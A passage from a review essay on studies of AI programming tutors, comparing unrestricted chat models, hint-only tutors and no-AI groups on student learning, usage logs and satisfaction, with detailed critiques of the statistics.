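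| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

This table is not good evidence that one way of using the AI teaches more than another, because the developers chose how to use it. Someone who already half understands Trio can ask a good question about it, while someone who is lost may have little choice but to paste in the error. The highest average also comes from just two people. Developers who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which counts against the idea that students learn by copying code out by hand.

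Liu and colleagues faced the same difficulty in a much larger sample. In their second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and these participants later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. The groups had scored about equally on the pretest, which makes the comparison more convincing, but three easy fraction problems are a weak measure of ability or motivation.

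Comparisons based on how people chose to use the assistant can be misleading. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI. An assistant they ignored can hardly have taught them fractions, so the gap must come from chance or from the kind of people who chose not to use it. People who asked for answers scored 12 points below the group without AI, and self-selection could account for some of that gap too.

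Contractor and Reyes read their students' ChatGPT conversations and found a similar split. A week later, students who had used AI for explanations scored 0.24 standard deviations above the group without AI, while those who had used it only to do the work scored 0.24 below. But only about six students had used it only to do the work, so their result could easily be luck.

Lehmann and colleagues came closer to a proper test by accident. In their first experiment, the laboratory's computers unintentionally blocked copy and paste. Three weeks later, they repeated the experiment with copy and paste working. Compared with the earlier AI group, students with AI now asked for about three more solutions each, but no more explanations. They got through 1.7 more exercises and scored about the same on the final test.

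Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but understand each one less. Their evidence is that, among students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could paste solved 1.4 fewer questions on the final test. Without this adjustment for exercises completed, the extra solutions did no measurable harm. The adjustment is questionable because pasting itself raises the number of exercises completed. A student who did 12 exercises alone and had ChatGPT do six more is compared with a stronger student who did 18 alone. Bergh and Vassar refused to adjust for time on task for the same reason.

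Lehmann and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm in a field study of 113 master's students in two introductory Python courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They measured how closely each homework answer resembled solutions that ChatGPT had written. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions. To better isolate the effect of using ChatGPT, the researchers used its outages, which cut students off at times unrelated to their ability. They estimated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on every later question by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1.

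The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimate is too large to believe, since ten such answers would lower a student's grade on each later question by 0.6 in a course where the average was 0.95. The later questions were also homework, which students could do with ChatGPT, so the grades don't measure unaided skill.

At UNSW, 15 of the 29 students with ChatGPT pasted in the task and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar don't compare the two groups' recall. They describe one student, excluded from the analysis, who asked ChatGPT to tutor with questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation became circular and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second task. Asking a model to tutor may not be enough if it tutors poorly.

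Only an experiment that randomly assigns the kind of help students get can show whether asking for answers causes the losses. Bastani et al. and Bassner et al. ran such experiments, comparing ordinary chat models with tutors that guide students.

### Who benefits, and whether they can tell

In Lehmann and colleagues' laboratory experiments, AI helped students who started with more knowledge. Its effect on final test scores was about 2.5 questions larger for students who scored above the median on the first test than for the rest. AI made almost no difference to the weaker group's final test scores. Lehmann and colleagues' claim that AI harms weaker students holds only for their adjusted measure of understanding.

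We would expect the reverse from cognitive load theory, according to which beginners should gain most from complete solutions. The design of the lessons may explain the result. Each lesson already included an example and had only one exercise, so once ChatGPT had solved the exercise, the student had nothing left to practise on. The analysis was also exploratory, and nearly everyone in it was a beginner, so the "stronger" students were not strong programmers. In Shen and Tamkin's study, where the developers were much more experienced, average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience.

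Students may not notice when AI isn't helping them. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, students with AI rated their own learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than students without AI who had improved by the same amount. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much AI would have raised their score on the delayed test. They guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, but the actual figure was 3.9. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0.

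The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have had a fair idea of what they had missed. The group without AI reported learning more and did learn more. Some who used AI wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. They had enough experience to recognise a gap in their knowledge, but a student in the second week of a first course may not.

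## Experiments with AI that gives hints or explains errors

Several teams have randomly assigned students to different kinds of AI help. Some have tested AI that explains error messages, usually by measuring how quickly students fix a program. A few have compared unrestricted chat models with tutors that only give hints, and then tested all the students without AI help.

### Explaining the error message

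In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) gave 106 students six broken C programs to fix. For each program, each student saw either the compiler's ordinary message, an explanation written by an expert, or one written by GPT-4, chosen at random. Students with GPT-4's explanation were faster than those with the compiler's message on only one of the six programs, and slower on another. The expert's explanations did better than GPT-4's on four programs according to the paper's results table, or five according to its conclusion.

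Only about 35 students saw each kind of message for each program, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from GPT-4. But that was enough students to detect a benefit from the expert's explanations. A good explanation can therefore speed up a repair, and GPT-4's were usually not good enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because no course can have an expert explain every broken program.

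*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (2024) reports a much larger trial with a more favourable result. Stanford researchers ran it in a free online programming course with 8,762 students from 146 countries. Students who received error messages written by an OpenAI model repeated an error on their next attempt 23.1% less often than students with standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve it. These figures are relative, so if students with standard messages repeated an error 40 times out of 100, for example, the others would have repeated it about 31 times.

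The two results may not conflict. Santos and Becker measured time, and a long explanation takes time to read even if it saves an attempt. The Stanford trial was also about 80 times as large, so it could detect much smaller effects.

Time and number of attempts don't measure learning, though. A message containing the corrected line would probably do very well on both, because the student could paste it in and move on.

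Three studies from 2026 add detail, but all used models from 2024. Moraru and colleagues found no significant gain from rewritten Python error messages, but their less skilled group had only 38 participants. Six of the 13 who saw the standard message fixed the program, compared with seven of the 13 who saw the brief rewrite and five of the 12 who saw the longer, more supportive one. These groups are too small to show whether explanations help novices. Among the more skilled participants, the fix rate was 68% with the standard message and 82% and 90% with the two rewrites. If this gap is real, it may be because a clear explanation is more useful to someone who already knows how to act on it.

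Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, studied a university Python course with 215 students. When a program failed its tests, the system randomly gave the student a short written hint, a new test case meant to break the program, or only the usual test results. GPT-4o mini wrote the hints, with instructions to focus on one important issue and not to suggest code changes.

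Students who got hints were more likely to eventually reach a correct solution (odds ratio 2.33). Heickal and Lan interpret this as more than twice as likely, but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, if 80% of students succeeded without AI, an odds ratio of 2.33 would mean that about 90% succeeded with hints.

The test cases had no clear benefit. About a third of them were faulty, but even students who got valid ones didn't need fewer further attempts. Heickal and Lan think beginners lack the debugging skills to use even a correct example of their code failing. This suggests that a tutor can say too little, since a counterexample alone reveals almost nothing about the solution but also seems to help very little.

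Before each weekly lab, students could do optional exercises, without AI feedback, that tested them on the previous lab. Heickal and Lan could have used these exercises to measure learning, but they do not compare the groups on them. They describe their results as short-term associations.

In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) varied how much help students got in an online web development course. When a student's program failed, GPT-4o wrote one of three kinds of message about it.

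| Message | Time to a correct solution, compared with no AI message | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three problems, with advice on what to do next | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| One problem, with advice | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Up to three problems, described without advice | 18% less | 18% fewer |

Messages without advice worked about as well as the others, so a tutor may be able to describe a problem and stop there without slowing students down. However, the analysis covers only exercises that students solved within 30 minutes, so it leaves out anyone who gave up, and nobody tested the students afterwards.

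### Taking the hints away

Researchers can test whether students learn from explanations only by taking the explanations away. Pankiewicz and Baker (2024) did this in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, a study of a first-semester C# course at a Polish university. In the first half of each of the 14 exercise modules, students in the experimental group received a GPT-4 hint whenever their program had a compile-time error. They got no hints in the second half, where the exercises were harder. The control group never received hints. The analysis covers 97 students who were new to programming, of whom only 61 submitted any work.

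Pankiewicz and Baker compared how often each of the six most common errors appeared in the two groups' submissions. While hints were available, the hint group did better on two errors and had worse or mixed results on the other four. After the hints stopped, it did better on five. The exception was an error in converting one type of data to another, which takes more understanding to fix than a missing semicolon. Pankiewicz and Baker suggest that hints can give students lasting skills, at least for simple errors.

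This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they compared lines on charts without testing whether the differences were statistically significant. If the groups did not differ and the six errors were independent, the hint group would still do better on at least five of them about 11% of the time.

The pattern is also strange because the second half of one module came before the first half of the next. Students who had learned to avoid an error should therefore have made it less often in all later modules, even while hints were available. Perhaps students checked their code less carefully when they knew a hint would follow.

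*Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) appears to analyse the same trial, this time with 257 students at all levels of experience, and reaches a less hopeful conclusion. While hints were available, the hint group's final scores on the exercises were 2.9 percentage points higher than the control group's. The hint group also had fewer cases of "wheel spinning", where a student submits seven or more times without solving the exercise. Almost all of these advantages disappeared when the hints stopped. The exception, in time spent on hard exercises, was the only significant result in 16 comparisons, about what chance alone would produce.

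Yet Zhou and colleagues' results don't show that the benefit vanished. The hint group solved 2.8 percentage points more of its exercises while it had hints and 1.6 points more after the hints stopped. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so both could easily reflect the same small benefit.

The exercises also left little room for improvement. Even students who scored zero on the pretest solved an estimated 84% of the later exercises without ever having had hints. When nearly everyone does well, differences between groups are hard to detect, which researchers call a ceiling effect. The hard exercises left more room, with an estimated 62% solved. The former hint group did 3.4 points better on these, but the margin of error was about 8 points.

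Zhou and colleagues suggest that students saw too few hints to learn much from them, because fewer than 10% of submissions had compile-time errors. But novices saw many hints. Pankiewicz and Baker counted 1,222 for 3,487 novice submissions, or about 35 per 100.

The content of the hints may better explain the weak results. One hint told the student to add a semicolon at the end of a particular line, which is the entire repair. Zhou and colleagues describe the hints as guidance without explicit code corrections, but this one gave the correction in words. On the five-level ladder for the array bug, it would be at level 4, where the tutor describes the fix. A student who gets such hints all term practises making corrections but gets little practice in finding faults.

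The students may still have had help after the hints stopped. The exercises were voluntary and did not count towards the grade, and anyone could open ChatGPT in another window.

### Free answers, hints or no AI

The best-known comparison of unrestricted AI, restricted AI and no AI comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT with GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took exams without AI.

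| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group's average. If that group averaged 50 marks out of 100 in the exam, a 17% loss would be 8.5 marks. On the practice problems, GPT Tutor's students scored 127% higher than the control group. Nobody can score more than full marks, so the control group averaged at most about 44%, and the problems must have been hard.

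Bastani and colleagues write that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, GPT Base had instructions to act as a mathematics tutor. That instruction was therefore not enough to prevent the loss in learning.

GPT Tutor's result is more puzzling because its students scored more than twice as high in practice as those who had only a textbook, but did no better in the exam. Solving all those extra problems by themselves should have prepared them better, so the hints probably got many of them through steps they still could not do alone. A tutor can do this without stating an answer. The three leading questions about the array loop, for example, leave the student nothing to work out.

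Something other than withholding answers may have prevented the loss. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, GPT Tutor also included input from teachers. This could have made its help more accurate or better suited to the class, which might explain why its students did so much better during practice than those with GPT Base. A fourth group, with the teachers' input and full answers, would have separated the effect of that input from the effect of withholding answers.

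The trial is large, but its students came from about fifty classes. Students in the same class share a teacher and influence one another, so they provide less information than 1,000 unconnected people would. The sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

In *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), Patrick Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich report an experiment in which 275 of the university's students worked on one programming task. The students had either ChatGPT, a tutor called Iris that gave hints but withheld full solutions, or ordinary web resources without AI. Both AI groups scored significantly higher on the task than the group without AI, but neither did measurably better on tests of concepts or code reading.

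Students in both AI groups also reported less frustration and mental effort. Only Iris raised intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task because it is interesting. This could matter in a course with a high drop-out rate, but a single task can't show whether students with Iris would keep going longer.

The university's summary also warns that students with free access to solutions fall into a "comfort trap" and learn less. The results it reports don't support this, because the ChatGPT group showed no measurable loss in learning compared with either of the other groups. They do support a more modest worry. Working with ChatGPT felt easier and produced better programs, which gave students good reason to think it was going well, but they learned no more than students who used a search engine.

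### A hint-only tutor in last place

In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested its own learning system on competitive programming, in which students solve difficult puzzles under contest conditions. Most participants were first-year undergraduates, but they were studying algorithms, a much more advanced topic than a beginner's first exercise with arrays.

The experiment had three groups, all using the same underlying model, and no comparison group without AI. One group used an unrestricted chat model. Another used the model in the role of a teacher that could not give complete solutions. The third used AI Cosmos, which also withheld complete solutions but added a workspace where students could write, run and debug their code alongside the AI.

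In each of two training sessions, students solved one problem with the AI, a second with help only if they needed it, and a third alone. They needed full marks on all three to move on. A week later they took a test with two new problems. Two experts, who did not know which group each student was in, scored the programs and judged whether each was a substantially complete and correct version of the intended algorithm. In the table, a mastered problem is one for which the student's program met this standard.

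| Group | Students | Average score out of 100 | Problems mastered, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chat model | 17 | 61.5 | 0.76 |
| Teacher that withheld full solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 0.50 |
| AI Cosmos | 19 | 68.0 | 1.11 |

The answer-withholding teacher came last on both measures, but the overall difference in scores was not statistically significant. Its students scored 11.7 points below the unrestricted group, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true difference could be anything from a large loss to a useful gain.

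The team emphasises that AI Cosmos produced significantly more mastery than the teacher, but the teacher's group was the weakest. Among programs that earned any marks, 68% showed mastery with AI Cosmos and 45% with the unrestricted model, a gap that could be due to chance.

Of 140 recruits, 100 took the first test and only 54 completed the programme. Some already knew the material and didn't need the training. Others may have left because they could not get full marks on the practice problems. In that case, those who took the final test were mainly students who had already solved similar problems alone, and any difference between the groups would be smaller than among ordinary students.

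Still, the result is a useful warning that a rule against giving solutions does not by itself produce good teaching. In the easier of the two courses, which covered basic algorithms, students with the teacher scored 22 points lower on the final test than on the first. The groups were tiny and the two tests contained different problems, so the drop may mean little, but we would expect it if students had needed a worked example and received questions instead.

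The order was different in the team's other trial, in which 111 students studied problems in civil and criminal law. Students who used the model as a teacher improved by 18.5 points and those who used the ordinary chat model by 15.7, again without a significant difference. Neither trial shows that a teaching role in the prompt reliably helps or harms.

### How much a null result rules out

The full title of Bassner and colleagues' paper begins "Less stress, better scores, same learning", but the experiment was too small to establish that learning was the same. With about 92 students in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly 0.3 standard deviations. A loss as large as the one Bergh and Vassar found in students' recall after using ChatGPT would probably have shown up in a comparable test. But the experiment could easily have missed a loss or gain of 0.2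 standard deviations, which would matter over a whole course.

To show that two kinds of help are equally good, researchers must first decide how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the true difference is smaller. With a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 770 students in each group, even if the groups' averages turned out to be identical. None of these programming trials with an unaided test had nearly that many students.

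Short sessions make the problem worse. Suppose one practice session without AI raises a student's score by 0.2 standard deviations, and a very good tutor makes the session 50% more effective. The tutor would then add only 0.1 standard deviations, and an experiment would need nearly 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Bassner and colleagues' students did a single task, so a null result was likely even if Iris was a good tutor. Over a term, the same advantage could build up to an effect that a much smaller trial would detect.

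The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in learning. The competitive programming trial had only two problems, and most programs were either nearly perfect or clearly incomplete, so a student who had learned half of an algorithm might score the same as one who had learned nothing. A test that is too easy would also hide differences, because students who had learned little could still do well. Ideally, students who practised well would usually solve the problems and other students usually wouldn't, but it is hard to choose such problems before knowing how much the students will learn.

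These weaknesses limit how far one can take the popular conclusion that withholding answers prevents harm but adds no learning. That conclusion fits Bastani and colleagues' result well. In Munich, however, free ChatGPT did no measurable harm, so Iris had no visible loss to prevent. At Tsinghua, the comparison went slightly in the other direction, and there was no group without AI. For novice programmers, the conclusion is mostly an extrapolation from school mathematics. It is plausible because copying a solution takes away practice in both subjects, but no programming trial described here has found both that AI harms learning and that withholding answers prevents that harm.

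The group without AI is also a tougher comparison in a trial than it would be at home. In a supervised session, a student who gets stuck has a textbook or the web and little else to do, so they may keep working, while at home they can simply quit. A hint-only tutor that did no better than unaided practice in the classroom could still help a student at home if it kept them working on a problem they would otherwise have abandoned. But a student at home can also leave the tutor and ask an unrestricted chat model for the answer. Supervised trials prevent students from either quitting or switching to a chat model, so they can't show which matters more.

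### Choosing the practice problems

The clearest gain on a programming exam came from changing the practice problems. Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with nearly 800 students in Taiwan who were learning Python. All of them had the same AI tutor, which withheld answers. The system also adapted the practice problems to each student for some of them, and those students did better on the final exam.

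Both groups had the same tutor, so its refusal to give answers cannot explain the difference, and the trial does not show whether the tutor itself helped. But the result fits the idea of a zone of proximal development, in which students learn most from tasks they can almost do. If a problem is far too hard, a tutor has to either leave the student stuck or give away most of the solution. With a better-chosen problem, a small hint may be enough.

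A good next exercise for the student whose loop starts at 1 might be another array program in which the same mistake produces obviously wrong output. For example, the program could store `i + 5` in each slot, so that a patch setting the first slot to 0 would no longer pass. The student would then have a reason to look at the loop again without the tutor pointing to it.

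## What students do with AI tutors in real courses

Outside supervised trials, students can ignore an AI tutor, wait until the night before a deadline to use it, or open another chatbot. Usage logs and surveys show how much of the over-help comes from students' own requests, but they are poor evidence of what students learn.

### How often students want the answer

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,650 messages in 500 conversations from four university courses, scoring the conversations on six measures. Three of the courses, in biochemistry, medical sciences and introductory data science, offered optional chatbots that guided students with questions and hints. The fourth, an upper-level computer science course, built an unrestricted assistant into its weekly assignments.

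| Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Conversational engagement | A long exchange in which the student follows up, refers back and acknowledges replies |
| Learning orientation | Questions about how and why, as opposed to requests for a result |
| Scaffolding resistance | Asking for the answer when the tutor offers a hint, or (at half weight) ignoring the hint |
| Assignment dependency | Signs that the student is working through set questions |
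| Crisis mode | Panicky wording, blunter requests and late-night use around assessments |
| Usage concentration | A large share of the semester's use falling on a few days |

GPT-5, which did most of the scoring, classed 92% of conversations with the unrestricted assistant as answer-seeking and 2% as exploratory, compared with 66.5% and 15.5% for the tools that gave hints. Students therefore mostly wanted answers, even from tools designed to withhold them. The unrestricted assistant also scored slightly higher on engagement, so a long and lively conversation is not evidence that a student is exploring the subject.

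"Answer-seeking" is a broad label, though. The medical sciences tool had the lowest learning orientation of all, although students were using it as intended, to be quizzed on past exam questions. Kobler and colleagues' abstract also describes students pasting in assignment questions word for word, but human raters found no dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked. For the quiz tool, automatic scoring flagged 72% of conversations as assignment-related, while human raters flagged only 7%.

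Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, found a very different pattern in a much larger set of logs. Of the 142,526 messages that 309 cybersecurity students sent to a Socratic tutor in one semester, only 3.5% were direct requests for a solution. These students had already passed programming courses, and they may have learned that asking was pointless because the tutor did not have the solutions.

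The two studies also count differently. Kobler and colleagues classified whole conversations, while Tompkins and colleagues classified single messages and counted only explicit requests. A student who pastes in broken code and an error message probably wants the code fixed but hasn't said so. Among conversations where students kept submitting code and errors, only about a quarter contained a direct request for the solution. Beginners very often start by pasting in code and an error, so any estimate of how many want the answer depends on how researchers classify those messages.

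### Deadlines and late nights

DCC Sidekick, a successor to `dcc --help`, lets UNSW students continue the conversation after the first explanation of an error. *Scaling CS1 Support with Compiler-Integrated Conversational AI* (Renzella, Vassar and colleagues, 2024) covers the first seven weeks of a C course with about 1,200 students. In that time, 959 students opened 11,222 sessions and received 17,982 explanations. Use peaked on Mondays, when the weekly assessments were due.

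Students did 56% of this use outside business hours. The hours from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. make up two thirds of the day, so use per hour was higher in the daytime. But 10% of use came between midnight and 6 a.m., when no staff were available. Even in the daytime, human help was slow. In an earlier term's help sessions, students waited 38 minutes on average, and tutors resolved only 74% of their questions.

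Only about a quarter of the sessions went beyond the first explanation. The rate was higher for run-time errors (35%) than for compile-time errors (23%), perhaps because run-time errors are usually harder to trace. In the other sessions, students may have understood the error, given up or gone elsewhere. The published figures don't show which, or how many students asked for code.

Deadlines also shaped use in the courses that Kobler and colleagues studied. For each optional tool, a single week accounted for a large part of the semester's use, from 41% for one tool to almost 60% for another. Students used the built-in assistant much more evenly across the semester, but mostly to get answers. Kobler and colleagues conclude that how a course deploys a tool matters more than the tool's design or students' preferences. Their data can't establish this, because the only built-in tool was also the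 only unrestricted one and the only one in a computer science course.

A comparison within the biochemistry course is more informative. Students first used a chatbot that gave answers when pressed, then a stricter one that replied only with guiding questions until they showed understanding. Scaffolding resistance rose from 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strictness may have caused the increase, but students also used the second chatbot later in the semester, when they were more tired and closer to their exams.

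### A tutor that students rarely asked

Students may also not use a tutor at all. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In some grades, students practised on the online learning platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions but withholds answers. The other grades had their usual lessons, often with other practice software.

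The Khan Academy students gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, and 0.08 in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to the practice, since earlier research found similar gains per hour on Khan Academy without AI. The trial can't isolate Khanmigo's effect because none of its students used the platform without it.

In the second-year logs of 563 students, 96% messaged the tutor at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

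| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

A student who replies with only an answer may be making no effort, or may be doing what a Socratic tutor asks. Students requested the answer in at most one message in eight. They may have learned that Khanmigo wouldn't give it, but this is a guess, because the trial had no version that did for comparison.

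In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and the logs show no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Chalkbeat, an education news site, describes a smaller experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues in which a chatbot appeared unprompted and students could move on only after answering correctly. These students worked more slowly but more accurately, and their advantage on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

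The trial shows that a tutor can avoid giving answers and still have little effect because students don't talk to it. However, these were schoolchildren doing remedial mathematics, and a programming student whose code won't compile has a more pressing reason to ask for help.

### Heavy use and low marks

Students who ask an AI tutor the most questions often do worst in the exam. Valle Torre and colleagues found this in a Dutch high-school programming class of 18 students, who used a chatbot instructed to tutor Socratically. Midterm grades had a correlation of −0.50 with the number of questions a student asked and −0.85 with the share of those questions that sought a solution.

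Weaker students may use an AI tutor more because they need more help. This self-selection can make a useful tool look harmful. Suppose heavy use adds five marks to any student's exam result. Heavy users could still score lower on average than light users if they started far enough behind.

| Group | Mark without heavy use | Mark with heavy use | Number of heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weaker students | 50 | 55 | 40 |
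| 50 stronger students | 80 | 85 | 10 |

The heavy users average 61 marks and the others 74. A teacher who compared only these averages would conclude that the tutor lowers students' marks by 13, although it helped everyone who used it heavily.

Comparing students of similar ability would solve the problem in this example, but researchers have to measure ability first. Valle Torre and colleagues adjusted for students' self-reported programming experience and found that the link between the number of questions and grades was no longer statistically significant. They take this as evidence of self-selection. That is plausible, but the p-value only rose from 0.034 to 0.084, crossing the usual threshold of 0.05, and 18 students are too few to show that the link had disappeared. They don't report the same adjustment for solution-seeking questions, so their claim that these were "detrimental to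 performance" is too strong.

After the midterm, the researchers explained the difference between instrumental and executive help-seeking and discussed each student's own questions with them. The share of executive questions then fell significantly. Average grades rose from 7.28 to 7.56, but the increase was not significant, and the two exams covered different material. One student went from mostly executive to mostly instrumental questions, yet their grade still dropped from 5.50 to 4.37. Teaching students to ask better questions may be worthwhile, but it does not replace the programming practice they have missed.

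Self-selection can also work the other way. In *Motivations for Using AI Tools in an Introductory Programming Class*, Varone, Fudge and colleagues (2026) combined a survey, chatbot logs and midterm scores from a Python course for students outside computer science. Their chatbot would write full solutions on request. They expected students taking the course for outside rewards to use it most, but these students used it less. Students with more interest in programming itself seemed to use it more, although that result was weaker. If keen students use a tool most, its use can be associated with better results even when the tool doesn't help.

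Varone and colleagues found almost no correlation between midterm scores and either the number of messages (0.03) or the number of sessions (0.09). With only 33 students, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.33 either way, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. The logs also excluded ChatGPT and other outside tools. Early results from sorting the messages by type suggest that executive questions go with lower scores and instrumental questions with higher ones, a difference that the total number of messages hides. Randomised trials found similar splits among students given AI, but in both cases students chose what to ask, so the type of question may not have caused the difference.

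In the same study, students' reports of how much they used AI had almost no relation to their logged use (a correlation of 0.09), so asking students is not a reliable way to measure use. One student who claimed never to use AI had several sessions in the logs. Some of the gap may come from students using other tools, but that can't explain why this student reported no use at all.

### What students and teachers say they want

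Students tend to describe a good tutor when researchers ask them in general terms what they want. In *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education* (2024), students said they wanted simple steps and broad cues rather than finished solutions, as well as fast, accurate help at any hour.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 students and 50 educators for *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*. Students were more likely to prefer direct help they could act on, while educators generally preferred hints that left the reasoning to the student. The same student could want either kind of help, depending on how close the deadline was.

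The educators feared that students would rely too much on AI to do their work. They rated requests to generate code as the least valuable kind of question for learning, and some wanted students to have to explain any code the AI wrote. But only 18% of the educators would ban AI from programming courses, and 53% agreed that it benefits learning, compared with 40% of the students.

Teachers don't always address these fears in their instructions. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined chatbot prompts that schoolteachers wrote for their own classes, and only 19.6% of the prompts included an instruction not to give direct answers. Some teachers may have assumed the chatbot would avoid giving them anyway, and others may have set tasks for which a direct answer did no harm.

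### Leaving for another chatbot

The best evidence on whether students abandon a restrictive tutor comes from a randomised experiment. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, gave 132 students in a first Python course three short tasks and one of four tutors based on GPT-4o. Two tutors gave brief, direct explanations without complete solutions, and two replied only with guiding questions. One tutor of each kind could see the exercise and the student's code.

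Overall, 15% of students said they had also used another chatbot. The rate was highest for the Socratic tutor that could see the code, at 23% (only seven of 30 students), compared with 9% to 15% for the other tutors, but the differences were not significant. The most common reason for using another chatbot was inadequate guidance. Four students complained of going in circles, and one said the tutor kept answering questions with more questions.

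The rate in an ordinary course is probably higher, because the experiment excluded students who never used the assigned tutor, and its tasks earned only a little extra credit, so students were under little pressure. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (Ma, Krone Martins and Lopes, 2024) describes an earlier course with 455 students. About half of them used the optional hint-only tutors, while 56% of those surveyed said they used several AI tools for homework.

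*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (2025) studied a tool that let students switch off the restrictions on its help. Students' main reasons for doing so were wanting help to solve the problem, time pressure, weak self-control and curiosity. Only the first suggests that the hints were bad, and better hints will do little for students who are short of time.

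*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a Socratic chatbot that a teacher built for about fifteen second-year students. The teacher found it excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". The account describes the problem well, though it is one person's impression of a very small class.

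### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

Developers often defend a tutor by reporting that students like it. In *Iris*, Bassner, Frankford and Krusche (2024) surveyed users of an early version of the Munich tutor. Of the 121 students whose answers they analysed, 92% felt comfortable asking it questions without fear of judgement, and 50% said it had improved their understanding. The students' comfort matters because someone who is afraid to look stupid may never ask a human tutor. Their reports of better understanding are guesses, because they can't know how much they would have learned without the tutor.

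The survey also included only students who had sent at least ten messages, which 221 of the 1,655 enrolled students had done. Students who gave up on Iris after a few messages were not counted. With this cutoff, a tutor's average rating could rise because the students it helped least stopped using it.

Kobler and colleagues tested the link between satisfaction and behaviour on 100 conversations between ChatGPT and students of English writing, who had rated its replies. The correlation between satisfaction and learning orientation was −0.02, so students who explored were about as satisfied as students who wanted answers. This doesn't show the "inversion" that Kobler and colleagues also describe, in which features that please students make a tutor less effective. They didn't measure satisfaction or learning in their own four courses.

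Students' dissatisfaction with a tutor is not a reliable sign of learning either. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, students rated the Socratic tutor that could see their code as the least helpful for completing the tasks. Students who used that tutor also gave the fewest fully correct explanations of a bug they had just fixed, 48% compared with 67% for the direct tutor that could see the code. This difference was also not significant, but it gives no support to the idea that the frustration helped them learn.

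### When students want the over-help

Students ask for some of the over-help they receive, and in those cases the model is aligned with its user but not with the purpose of the exercise. But many students in these logs asked for explanations.

Changing the tutor can fix the over-help that students don't want. But students who do want it can get it from another chatbot, and the tutor's logs don't show this, so the tutor can look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 students want the answer to an exercise. A lenient tutor gives 30 of them the solution, and the other 70 keep working with its hints. A strict tutor gives the solution to nobody, but 40 students leave and get it from ChatGPT. The strict tutor's logs show no leaked answers, even though ten more students got the solution than with the lenient tutor, and the teacher can't see what the 40 asked ChatGPT.

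These numbers are invented, and no study described here measured both sides of the trade-off. Researchers would have to track what students do outside the tool as well as in it, including in other browser tabs. A company would face the same problem if it made its general chat model withhold solutions from beginners, because they could still get solutions from its rivals' models.

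## Instructions, filters and help limits that leave the model unchanged

Most programming tutors run on a chat model that another company trained. Their developers usually can't retrain the model, but they control the text it receives and how much of its reply the student sees. They can write better instructions, check each reply before it appears, or make the next piece of help depend on what the student did with the last one.

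### From a ban to a template

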